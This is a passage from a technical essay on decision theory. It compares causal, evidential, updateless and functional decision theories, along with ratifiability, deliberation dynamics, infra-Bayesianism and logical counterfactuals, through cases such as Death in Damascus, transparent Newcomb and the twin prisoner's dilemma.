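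Causal decision theory therefore also has versions in which the probabilities vary with the act. In these versions, a causal theorist can accept Nozick's table with the columns "predictor right" and "predictor wrong". If q is the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the predictor would be right with probability q if the agent took one box and 1 − q if it took both. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, as usual. Gallow proves that imaging and Lewis's sum give the same values under fairly mild conditions. Whether a theory lets beliefs depend on the act is therefore partly a matter of how the calculation is written, and the substantive disagreement between Jeffrey and Lewis is over which kinds of dependence should count.

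Lewis's K is causally independent of the act, but the act can still be evidence about K. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better under every K. In other problems, the best act depends on P(K), and P(K) depends on what the agent expects to do.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper took the standard example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait for him there. Suppose that Death's predictions are perfect, that meeting Death costs the man 1,000, and that travelling to Aleppo costs 100:

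| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −1,000 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | −100 | −1,100 |

Let q be the probability that he will go to Aleppo. Since Death is never wrong, q is also the probability that Death will be there. The causal values are

U(stay) = −1,000(1 − q) and U(go) = −100 − 1,000q,

so going is better than staying by 900 − 2,000q. If he is sure that he will stay, he would do better by 900 to go. If he is sure that he will go, he would do better by 1,100 to stay. The two values are equal only at q = 0.45, where both are −550.

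So neither act is ratifiable, and a rule of making only ratifiable decisions would rule out both for the man in Damascus. Jeffrey, who introduced ratifiability, hoped that agents who followed such a rule could keep the evidential theory and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that the rule doesn't make the evidential and causal theories agree in every case.

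Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising the probabilities of its own acts. An act that looks better than average becomes more likely, which changes the agent's beliefs about the world and so changes how good the act looks. In one version of the rule, the agent multiplies each act's probability by the act's value and divides by the average value. If we add 1,100 to all the values in the table to make them non-negative, and the man starts at q = 0.5, staying looks better, so q falls to about 0.455, then to about 0.450, and settles at 0.45.

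In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) argues that an agent's present beliefs determine how it should rate its acts, but that it should act on those ratings only once it has taken in all the available evidence about what its acts would cause. That evidence includes the ratings themselves. At q = 0.5, the man rates staying higher, which is a reason to think that he will stay and therefore that Death will be in Damascus, so he isn't ready to act. At q = 0.45, he has nothing more to take into account. The acts are tied, and he may do either. Joyce takes 0.45 to measure the relative strength of the man's motives, not as advice to go to Aleppo 45% of the time. He says that the final choice is a matter of picking, as between two identical tins in a shop.

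In some decision problems, the agent will regret whichever option he picks as soon as he knows what he has picked. Arntzenius developed a "deliberational" decision theory in response to such cases. He thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the option, and he treats the agent's decision as the probability distribution on which deliberation settles. Joyce thinks the regret doesn't matter. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should end with an option. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the appeal to mixed decisions relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

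The equilibrium is also odd because the man values each act at −550 even though he is certain to meet Death. If he goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45, he should expect to lose 0.55 × 1,000 + 0.45 × 1,100 = 1,045. The causal theorist can explain the gap, because −550 is an average over the man's beliefs about where Death already is, not a forecast of how the trip will end. But the man might reasonably want to base his choice on the forecast. An evidential agent compares −1,000 with −1,100 and stays at home, and a UDT agent does the same. Tossing a coin to decide would help only if Death couldn't foresee the result.

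A theory of this kind also needs a rule for how beliefs about the world should change with beliefs about the act. Only one rule is sensible when the predictor is perfect, but Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem allows two. In this problem, you are deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. 30% of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Given the initial 30% chance that you have the lesion, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But someone who shoots is 75% likely to have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth −5.

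Deliberation settles when you think it 50% likely that you have the lesion, since shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0. How likely you then are to shoot depends on which belief you held fixed while deliberating. If you keep believing that the lesion is present in 75% of people who shoot and 12.5% of people who don't, you end up 60% likely to shoot. If you keep believing that having the lesion makes people 70% likely to shoot and lacking it makes them only 10% likely to, you end up 40% likely to shoot. Joyce leans towards the second rule but admits to having no principled argument against the first.

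### Deliberation that removes the dependence

Jeffrey and Ellery Eells hoped that deliberation would not only reach an equilibrium but also lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They extended the tickle defence by treating the agent's own beliefs and desires as the tickle. An agent that knew these by the time it acted would learn nothing more from its act, and so would take both boxes.

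Skyrms showed that an evidential agent deliberating about Newcomb's problem might never become certain that it will take one box. The agent prefers one box as long as one-boxing makes a full box more likely than two-boxing does by over 0.001. Suppose this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. An agent that starts out undecided becomes more confident that it will take one box until the difference falls to 0.001. Beyond that point, two-boxing looks better, so its confidence drops again. It ends up almost sure that it will take one box, but never certain. An agent that starts out nearly certain that it will take both boxes becomes completely certain, so the result of deliberation depends on the agent's initial beliefs about what it will do.

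Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption. In Huttegger's model, the difference keeps shrinking whether or not the agent is close to a decision, because the agent's growing knowledge of its own attitudes removes it. Deliberation then no longer settles in indecision, and every starting point inside the model leads to two-boxing. Huttegger doesn't claim that the two theories always agree. They can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a predictor who knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, as Newcomb's predictor easily could. The model assumes from the start that the correlation disappears, so it describes one way in which independence might return during deliberation, but it doesn't show what an agent should do if its act still provides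 evidence about the world when it has to choose.

### Whether agents can predict their own choices

0.45 is the man's probability for his own act while he is still deciding. Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have such a probability, arguing that deliberation crowds out prediction. If Levi is right, Skyrms's process can't start. Ratifiability could still be applied, since it uses only the probabilities that the agent would have after deciding. Jeffrey's theory couldn't use the usual definition of conditional probability, P(S | A) = P(S and A)/P(A), but some philosophers treat conditional probabilities as basic and don't need it. Lewis's sum uses only P(K), but the man in Damascus would have to base his P(K) on something other than what he expects to do.

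One reason to doubt that people have degrees of belief about their own acts is that philosophers often measure degrees of belief by the bets a person will accept. If someone offers the man good odds on his going to Aleppo, he has a new reason to go. Joyce replies that this makes bets a poor way to measure such beliefs, but doesn't show that the beliefs don't exist. A thermometer can similarly warm the liquid it is in. Joyce also holds that an agent who regards itself as free need not match its beliefs about its acts to its past record, because making up its mind gives it new evidence. This seems right about ordinary life, where people who haven't yet decided often say that they will probably stay in tonight. A UDT agent can avoid the dispute, because it supposes each output in turn and never needs to know how likely it is to return any of them.

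### When the agent has already seen the box

Causal and evidential agents both take the extra $1,000 in transparent Newcomb when they see a full box. Skyrms's kind of deliberation doesn't change this, because the agent can see the million dollars, and nothing it learns about its own intentions can change its belief that the money is there.

Once the agent has seen the box, its contents are causally and probabilistically independent of the act, so these theories have no dependence left to deal with, and even Savage's original formula applies without adjustment. UDT still gives different advice. The commenter's description of UDT as a way to restore independence therefore leaves out part of what it does, and even a fully general treatment of beliefs that depend on the act, such as Jeffrey's, wouldn't replace that part. Causal theorists would reject this part of UDT, because they hold that leaving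 the $1,000 behind is never rational, even if it may be rational to turn oneself into someone who would.

The probability that the agent sees a full box still depends on what it would do if it saw one, but P(S | A) can't express this dependence when A is a single act.

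## Theories in which beliefs are a function of the policy

P(S | A) can express more if a complete policy π takes the place of the single act A. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent then holds a function that takes a policy and returns a distribution over histories, where a history is a full record of what the agent sees and does. The agent picks the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), summed over all the histories h.

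For Newcomb's problem, the function is a small table:

| | Policy: one box | Policy: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 99% | 1% |
| Opaque box empty | 1% | 99% |

The first policy is worth $990,000 and the second $11,000. The table doesn't show why the columns differ, and these values are the same whether the predictor scanned the agent's brain or simulated it. The agent doesn't have to choose between conditioning and intervening, because it has no joint distribution over policies and histories. It also doesn't need a probability for its own choice. In transparent Newcomb, the table has four columns, one for each policy, and the best policy is worth $990,010, as before.

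In UDT 1.1, beliefs are already a function of the policy. McAllister's M(f, E), the probability of an execution history if the algorithm implements the mapping f, is P(h | π) in different notation. Dai derives this function from a list of world-programs, whereas the approach here starts with the function itself. Like Jeffrey's theory, this approach meets the request of the commenter who called UDT a patch.

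However, the function can be wrong in ways the formula doesn't show. The man who doesn't know whether S or T is his father could write down a function in which his father's identity varies with his policy, and he would again choose baseball for a bad reason.

### Learners that put values on acts

An agent that has no such function might try to learn from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it is doing, so they treat it the same either way, and careful days probably turn out better. But if the manufacturer makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in, and journeys take longer than the random trial suggested.

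Bell and colleagues study environments in which rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability. Taking one box pays 10 after a forecast of one-boxing and 0 otherwise. Taking both pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are

- taking one box: 10p
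- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Taking both always pays 5 more than taking one, yet the best policy is always to take one, which earns 10.

The learners in the paper keep a running estimate of the average reward from each act. They increasingly take the act with the highest estimate, while still trying the others now and then. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy is ratifiable, meaning that no act would do better while that policy is in force. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a learner that settles on a policy earns 5.

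This depends on the predictor knowing the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its randomising. If the predictor instead foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. It usually finds the money when it tries taking one box, so it learns to prefer one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's source code may know the probabilities of its choices without being able to foresee each one.

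Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, if avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and is worth 5. A learner that takes its top-rated act except for occasional experiments never mixes evenly, so it never settles. Learners that favour the better act less sharply can settle. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But in a three-act problem that Bell and colleagues construct, even these learners almost surely never settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near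 it.

A simpler case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always throwing rock is an optimal policy, since every game is a draw. But paper beats an opponent who always throws rock, so the learner moves to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the three, which is worth −3 on average. In simulations the learners kept switching, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never settle on a policy.

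A learner could estimate the value of whole policies instead. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually finds that such a learner converges on the best policy among those it considers. They leave open how practical this approach would be.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Defining P(h | π) requires an exact probability for every history under every policy, which is difficult for an agent whose world contains the agent itself and predictors at least as complicated as it is. Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 partly to relax this requirement. For each policy, an infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of distributions without specifying how likely each is to be correct. It evaluates each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, and chooses the policy for which this value is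 highest.

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that Newcomb's predictor is between 60% and 99% accurate. The worst case for one-boxing is an accuracy of 60%, which gives an expected $600,000. The worst case for two-boxing is 99%, which gives an expected $11,000, so the agent takes one box. If it can't rule out any accuracy from 0% to 100%, one-boxing guarantees nothing and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. A UDT agent with a prior over accuracies would still take one box if the mean of that prior was above 50.05%. Infra-Bayesianism therefore generalises the beliefs of UDT 1.1, which has one distribution per policy, but replaces its rule for choosing a policy.

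The general object is called an inframeasure. It is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a probability distribution that may have been scaled down, so that its total can be less than 1, and b is an amount of utility that the agent counts as guaranteed. A belief function Θ assigns an inframeasure over histories to each policy, and the value of a policy is

V(π) = the smallest value of m(U) + b among the pairs in Θ(π),

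where m(U) is the utility of the histories weighted by m.

The number b is used in updating. When the agent observes something, it removes from m all the histories in which it would have observed something else and adds their value to b. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads evaluates the policy of paying by keeping the heads history, which is worth $0, with weight 0.5 and setting b to 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, the contribution of tails. Paying is therefore worth $5,050, against $100 for refusing, so the agent still pays after updating. To calculate b, however, it has to know what its policy does in situations that it isn't in.

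Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first learning agent of this kind. When they gave it a single distribution, its choices matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly. They also gave it a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent takes one box with probability p, the policy is worth

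11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that point. This is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It had one distribution per policy, so considering the worst case made no difference. Aryal and colleagues say the agent takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an evidential agent, but an evidential agent that conditioned on its policy would make the same calculation.

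### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Kosoy and Diffractor's framework distinguishes three ways in which histories can depend on the policy.

A belief function is *causal* if it could have come from a set of environments that respond only to the acts the agent actually performs. One of Aryal and colleagues' experiments fits this description. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. On each round, an unknown mechanism sets the first machine's chance of paying out between 30% and 70%, and the second's between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round, compared with 0.3 for the first. It would do so even if the first kept paying more, which is sensible if the mechanism is adversarial but otherwise forgoes winnings. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of particular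 payout chances. A Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted chances equally likely would also have played the second machine.

With a *pseudocausal* belief function, the world may also contain forecasts of what the agent will do. These forecasts can be wrong, but if any history in which the agent contradicts the forecast counts as the best possible outcome, a wrong forecast must never leave the agent worse off than a correct one. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, the agent considers two histories, "I take one box and it is full" and "I take both and the opaque one is empty", without assigning probabilities to them. It judges each policy by its worst case. If its policy is to take one box, the second history is impossible and counts as the best outcome, so the worst case is the first history, in which it gets $1,000,000. If its policy is to take both, the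 first history is impossible and the worst case is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box to make the bad history impossible, and its reasoning doesn't involve what the predictor examined.

A purely causal belief function can reproduce this with an imaginary state called Nirvana, which has the highest possible utility. The agent enters Nirvana whenever it contradicts a forecast, but it never expects to get there because it always plans for the worst case.

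*Acausal* belief functions can depend on the policy in any way. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor requires one. Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if it sees that the large box is full, and both boxes if it sees that the large box is empty. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the agent would take both on seeing a full box, the agent finds the large box empty and takes the $1,000. It never sees a full box, so its actions can't contradict the forecast. A pseudocausal agent has to allow for this possibility, so it values the policy at $1,000. An acausal belief function can specify that the forecast matches the policy.

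The difference shrinks if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. With a 1% error rate, an agent wrongly classed as a two-boxer still finds the box full 1% of the time and can then contradict the forecast by leaving the $1,000 behind. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, the policy is worth 0.01N + $990 under the wrong forecast, compared with $990,010 under the right one. The wrong forecast is no worse for the agent than the right one if N is at least about $98.9 million, so an imaginary reward can make up for a small chance of refuting the forecast only if it is very large.

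Rewarding contradictions can also make an agent choose an act because it expected not to. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and an agent is 99.9% sure that it will turn left, which is worth 0.4. It thinks that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, which is worth 0. If it puts all this into one distribution and treats contradictions as worth 1, turning left has an expected utility of 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006 and turning right has an expected utility of 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, so it turns right. By the same reasoning, an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem by holding a separate distribution for each act and assigning no probabilities to its own choice, unlike Skyrms's deliberators, which need such probabilities.

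Planning for the worst can also lower an agent's payoff when the worst is unlikely. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one of two machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the player occasionally loses 1,000 on the 70% machine. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median shortfall from the best possible play was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure did exactly as well, but one that believed only 1% of worlds were risky had a median shortfall of 609.6. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this. The program handles only small problems, with a finite number of outcomes and no sequence of dependent decisions.

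### When a policy splits into separate choices

The number of complete policies quickly becomes too large for an agent to compare them all. An agent that chooses between two acts before each of ten yes-or-no observations has 1,023 possible observation histories, and therefore 2^1023 policies, about 9 × 10^307. In a sequence of posts called *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. One question was when an agent can use UDT 1.0, which considers only how to respond to its present observation, and still follow the best policy.

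An agent can find the best policy by choosing its act in each situation separately if expected utility is a constant plus a sum of contributions, one from each situation the agent might be in. The effect of changing an act in one situation then doesn't depend on what the policy does in the others.

Dai's game for two copies shows what goes wrong otherwise. If the copy that sees 1 answers A with probability p, and the copy that sees 2 answers A with probability q, the expected total is

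20(p + q − 2pq).

Because of the term pq, neither copy can tell which answer is better without knowing about the other copy. The absent-minded driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², similarly has a squared term because the same choice applies at both intersections.

Diffractor considers a weaker assumption, called local affineness, which applies the same condition only to the probability of the agent's next observation. It greatly simplifies the agent's beliefs. For ten yes-or-no observations, a full description of how the world responds to policies needs more than 10^300 numbers, while a locally affine one needs about four million. But it doesn't guarantee that the choice of policy splits up. In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability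 p with which the agent fights. Each probability is simple, but the policy is worth

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. The only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2, which is worth no more than the safe reward. The learners that Bell and colleagues describe could therefore settle only there.

Diffractor suggests looking for small improvements to a policy instead of trying to find the best one. The agent starts with a guess about its whole policy and works out whether doing slightly more of an act in its present situation would raise expected utility, including any effect through forecasts. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the probability of fighting, so the agent moves towards fighting a quarter of the time. It can do this without a random number generator. If it always fights when it expects to fight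 less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise always plays safe, an accurate estimate of how often it fights should stay near one quarter.

Small improvements may lead to a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the game for two copies, starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 leads to different answers and the full $20. But if p and q start equal, each step moves both towards 1/2, where the expected total is $10 and the slope is zero. This is the coordination failure that UDT 1.1 was meant to fix. Diffractor expects the method to work well in practice when there are very many possible policies, by analogy with the training of neural networks, but has not proved this.

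The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, discusses a conflict that limited agents also face about when to decide. An agent that plans everything at the start never wants to restrict its later self. An agent that waits can use more of what it has learned, as someone who bets on a coin after seeing it land does better than someone who bets beforehand. An agent with unlimited computing power faces no conflict, because it can choose the policy "bet on whichever side I see" at the start. A real agent can't list in advance everything it might notice, including the results of its own later calculations, so it has to leave some choices open. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence contains only the first five.

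## Where the arrows of the redrawn graph come from

UDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the forecast. That arrow has a physical basis, since the predictor examined the agent before filling the boxes. But UDT also relies on arrows that have no physical basis, and nobody has yet said precisely how an agent could work out where to draw them.

### Two graphs for the twin prisoner's dilemma

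An agent and her twin run the same source code. They sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full box. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who studied the agent, the twin has not studied anyone.

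MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs for this problem. In the first, every arrow is physical. The shared source code influences both the agent's policy and the twin's policy, and each policy influences one act. Intervening on the agent's policy means changing what the code compiles into on her machine alone. This cuts the arrow from the source code to her policy and leaves the twin as she was. If t is the probability that the twin cooperates, the agent's policies are worth

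- cooperating: $1,000,000 × t
- defecting: $1,000,000 × t + $1,000.

An agent who chooses a policy for its physical effects therefore defects. Her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because neither of them observes anything before choosing. In Newcomb's problem, moving the intervention from the act to the rule was enough, because nothing in the graph influenced the rule. Here the source code influences it, so conditioning on the rule favours cooperation, while intervening on it favours defection. EDT and CDT therefore disagree about rules in the same way they disagreed about acts.

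In the second graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's. Intervening on the agent's policy now means supposing that the code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it. The twin's policy changes along with the agent's, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

A programmer could get the same result from the first graph by going up another step and choosing the source code, and would write code that cooperates. But the agent already has her code, and may even be able to read it. She is uncertain about the result of a calculation, namely what her code will do, and in this version of the problem she can find that out only by deciding.

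### The same sum on two continents

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) uses a story adapted from Yudkowsky to show that physical arrows can't represent this kind of uncertainty. Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine out of cords and pegs. In Song Dynasty China, cartographers who have never heard of the Maya automate the abacus. Both groups happen to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. You don't know the product, so you think it 50% likely that its third digit is even. Then you learn that the Chinese machine shows an odd third digit. You should now expect the Mayan machine to show an odd one too, even though neither machine physically affects the other.

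The answer should be close to zero. But no physical influence connects the machines, so a graph with only physical arrows makes them independent and leaves the probability at 50%. It doesn't help to add a common cause somewhere in the distant past. Once you have inspected both machines and know that they multiply correctly, the common cause has nothing more to tell you, and the graph makes their outputs independent again. (Both machines show 751,197,424,428.)

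The remedy is to add a node for the product, with an arrow to each machine's output. In timeless decision theory, which Altair is describing, the agent likewise treats the output of its own decision algorithm as a node and draws arrows from it to everything that runs the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" when two physical systems compute the same function and so both depend on it. The dependence can be imperfect. Seeing one calculator show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 makes you fairly sure of what another will show, even though either might be faulty.

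The calculator example is a good reason to include logical nodes in an agent's beliefs. It is harder to make sense of intervening on such a node, as FDT requires. Suppose that 758,439 × 990,452 were larger by one. The product of 758,439 and 990,453 is 758,439 more, so it seems that it would have to be larger by one as well. But the original supposition also contradicts arithmetic, so we can't use arithmetic to decide which of its other results to keep.

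Even the direction of the arrows is partly a matter of choice. If two programs must give the same output, each output determines the other, but an arrow points only one way. MacDermott and colleagues draw the arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's because they take the agent's point of view. They mention that one could instead imagine the two policies causing each other.

### How an agent could find a logical arrow

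Randomly assigning rules to agents can show whether the rules physically influence a predictor's forecasts. In the same experiment on a pair of twins, the experimenter would give one twin a random rule and leave the other alone. The other twin would behave as before, so the experimenter would conclude that no arrow connects them. To get the second graph, the experimenter would have to change both twins' rules together, which requires deciding beforehand to treat the twins as a unit.

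MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT therefore has an "epistemic problem". We can often imagine how the world would look if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere, but we can't yet say how an agent could discover this from observation, even in principle. The mathematical intuition that Dai assumes in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the same problem.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Soares argues that agents have good reason to want this knowledge. He points out that once the world contains accurate predictors, the behaviour of an algorithm they predict can determine the future. Such an algorithm does better if its reasoning respects the world's causal structure, and better still if it also respects the logical structure. Even if he is right, an agent still needs some way to find out what the logical structure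 is.

*On Functional Decision Theory* grew out of Schwarz's referee report on a version of the FDT paper. FDT asks the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returned a different act from the one it in fact returns. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

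Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still be coherent. While supposing that its function returns "both boxes", the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function returns "one box". It is then certain of premises but rejects a conclusion that follows from them, which the probability axioms forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preferences, but that theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

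This second complaint applies to more than FDT. Anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic but only 50% confident about the third digit of a product has incoherent probabilities in the same sense. An agent with limited time has to reason like this whatever its decision theory, so the complaint counts more against using the theorem than against FDT.

It is harder to say how much else changes under the supposition. If the function returned a different act in this problem, it might also return different acts in other problems. In that case, Schwarz notes, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The same difficulty arose with the two products.

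Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem", which could be true because such agents are possible. This removes the logical arrow, but it doesn't settle the twin dilemma. If the agent supposes that she is the kind who cooperates, she still has to know whether to suppose the same of her twin, which is the question the arrow was meant to answer. An evidential theorist will say yes and a causal theorist no.

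### How far the arrows reach

Another case in *On Functional Decision Theory* concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0, and that if FDT recommended against having children, he would have had a 50% chance of never being born. A recommendation against children is then worth 50 and a recommendation in favour is worth 60, so FDT recommends having children. A causal agent notes that he already exists and chooses the childless life, worth 100.

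A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned alike. Schwarz answered that the father's reasoning only has to be likely to match the son's. A defender of FDT can accept the recommendation, since the case resembles transparent Newcomb with the son's existence in place of the million. But the recommendation depends on an arrow from the son's calculation to the father's. The two men presumably had different memories and partners, so their algorithms received different inputs. FDT has no agreed account of how different two calculations can be and still be connected by an arrow.

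Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Someone who is already being blackmailed for $1, and will never be blackmailed again, does better by paying. FDT agents do better only if one counts how rarely they are blackmailed, and they could be punished for following FDT in a hostile environment. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the $1, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

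For a world like ours, Schwarz would rather build a causal agent that cares about others. In his version of the twin dilemma, each twin gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who wants to minimise their combined sentence never does worse by staying silent, and cuts it by eight years if the other is silent too. This is a sensible way to design agents, but it doesn't settle what a selfish twin should do.

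### Conditioning under logical uncertainty

Dai hopes to do without logical interventions. In the comments on riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019), Dai explains that an agent evaluating an act has to condition on something like "I make this decision", and needs to know what "I" means. Dai's answer was to condition on a mathematical statement, "source code X outputs Y". An agent that could work out every mathematical truth would give this statement a probability of 0 or 1. The agent therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't worked out.

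In the twin dilemma, conditioning leads to cooperation without any arrow, because the twin also runs X and so cooperates if X outputs "cooperate". Conditioning also avoids Schwarz's round square as long as the agent gives the statement it conditions on a nonzero probability, just as one can consider what the Mayan machine would show if the third digit were even.

Dai finds this simpler than causal graphs and knows of no compelling argument for the graphs, but admits that evidential UDT has unresolved problems and is happy for others to pursue FDT. Soares says the disagreement was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Soares adds that the paper's formalism is general enough to include Dai's approach, even though the paper emphasises graphs. The two approaches can give different advice when a mathematical fact influences the agent's output instead of following from it, because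 conditioning takes the resulting correlation into account and intervening does not.

Dai also refers to Christiano's *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), which takes up the argument that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible. This can happen to a UDT agent that learns too much about itself.

### An agent that can prove its own output

An agent that is a deterministic program returns only one output on a given input. If it examines its own code, it may prove that it will return A, and then "I return B" contradicts what it knows. Its outputs are no longer logically independent of its beliefs about the world, since B is incompatible with every state it still considers possible. The probability of a state given B is then zero divided by zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles for agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that such an agent's environment isn't a function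 that it can try out on different acts.

An agent can get into trouble even before it has proved what it will do. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and reasons by searching for proofs. Let P be the statement

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P, and otherwise takes the $10. If P is provable, the agent takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from its axioms, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given a long enough search, the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller sum, even though everything it has proved is true.

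One safeguard is to have the agent first look for a proof that it won't take a certain option, and take that option at once if it finds such a proof. Any such proof would lead to a contradiction, so an agent with consistent axioms never finds one. This blocks the argument above, because the agent can't rule out any option by proof, but it doesn't establish what each option would lead to.

### An agent that can compute the forecast

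Knowing too much about the predictor can also be harmful. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed, the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, rather than simulating it. The agent runs UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor, so it works out the forecast before choosing. Whatever the forecast is, the agent then gives it probability 1, whether it supposes that it will take one box or both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

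In the usual Newcomb's problem, the chance of a wrong forecast is 1% whichever output the agent returns. Here, the agent has worked out that the forecast is "both boxes", so the forecast is certain to be right if the agent takes both and wrong if it takes one. The predictor's error is therefore no longer independent of the agent's output, and the forecast, which should have varied with the output, is now fixed.

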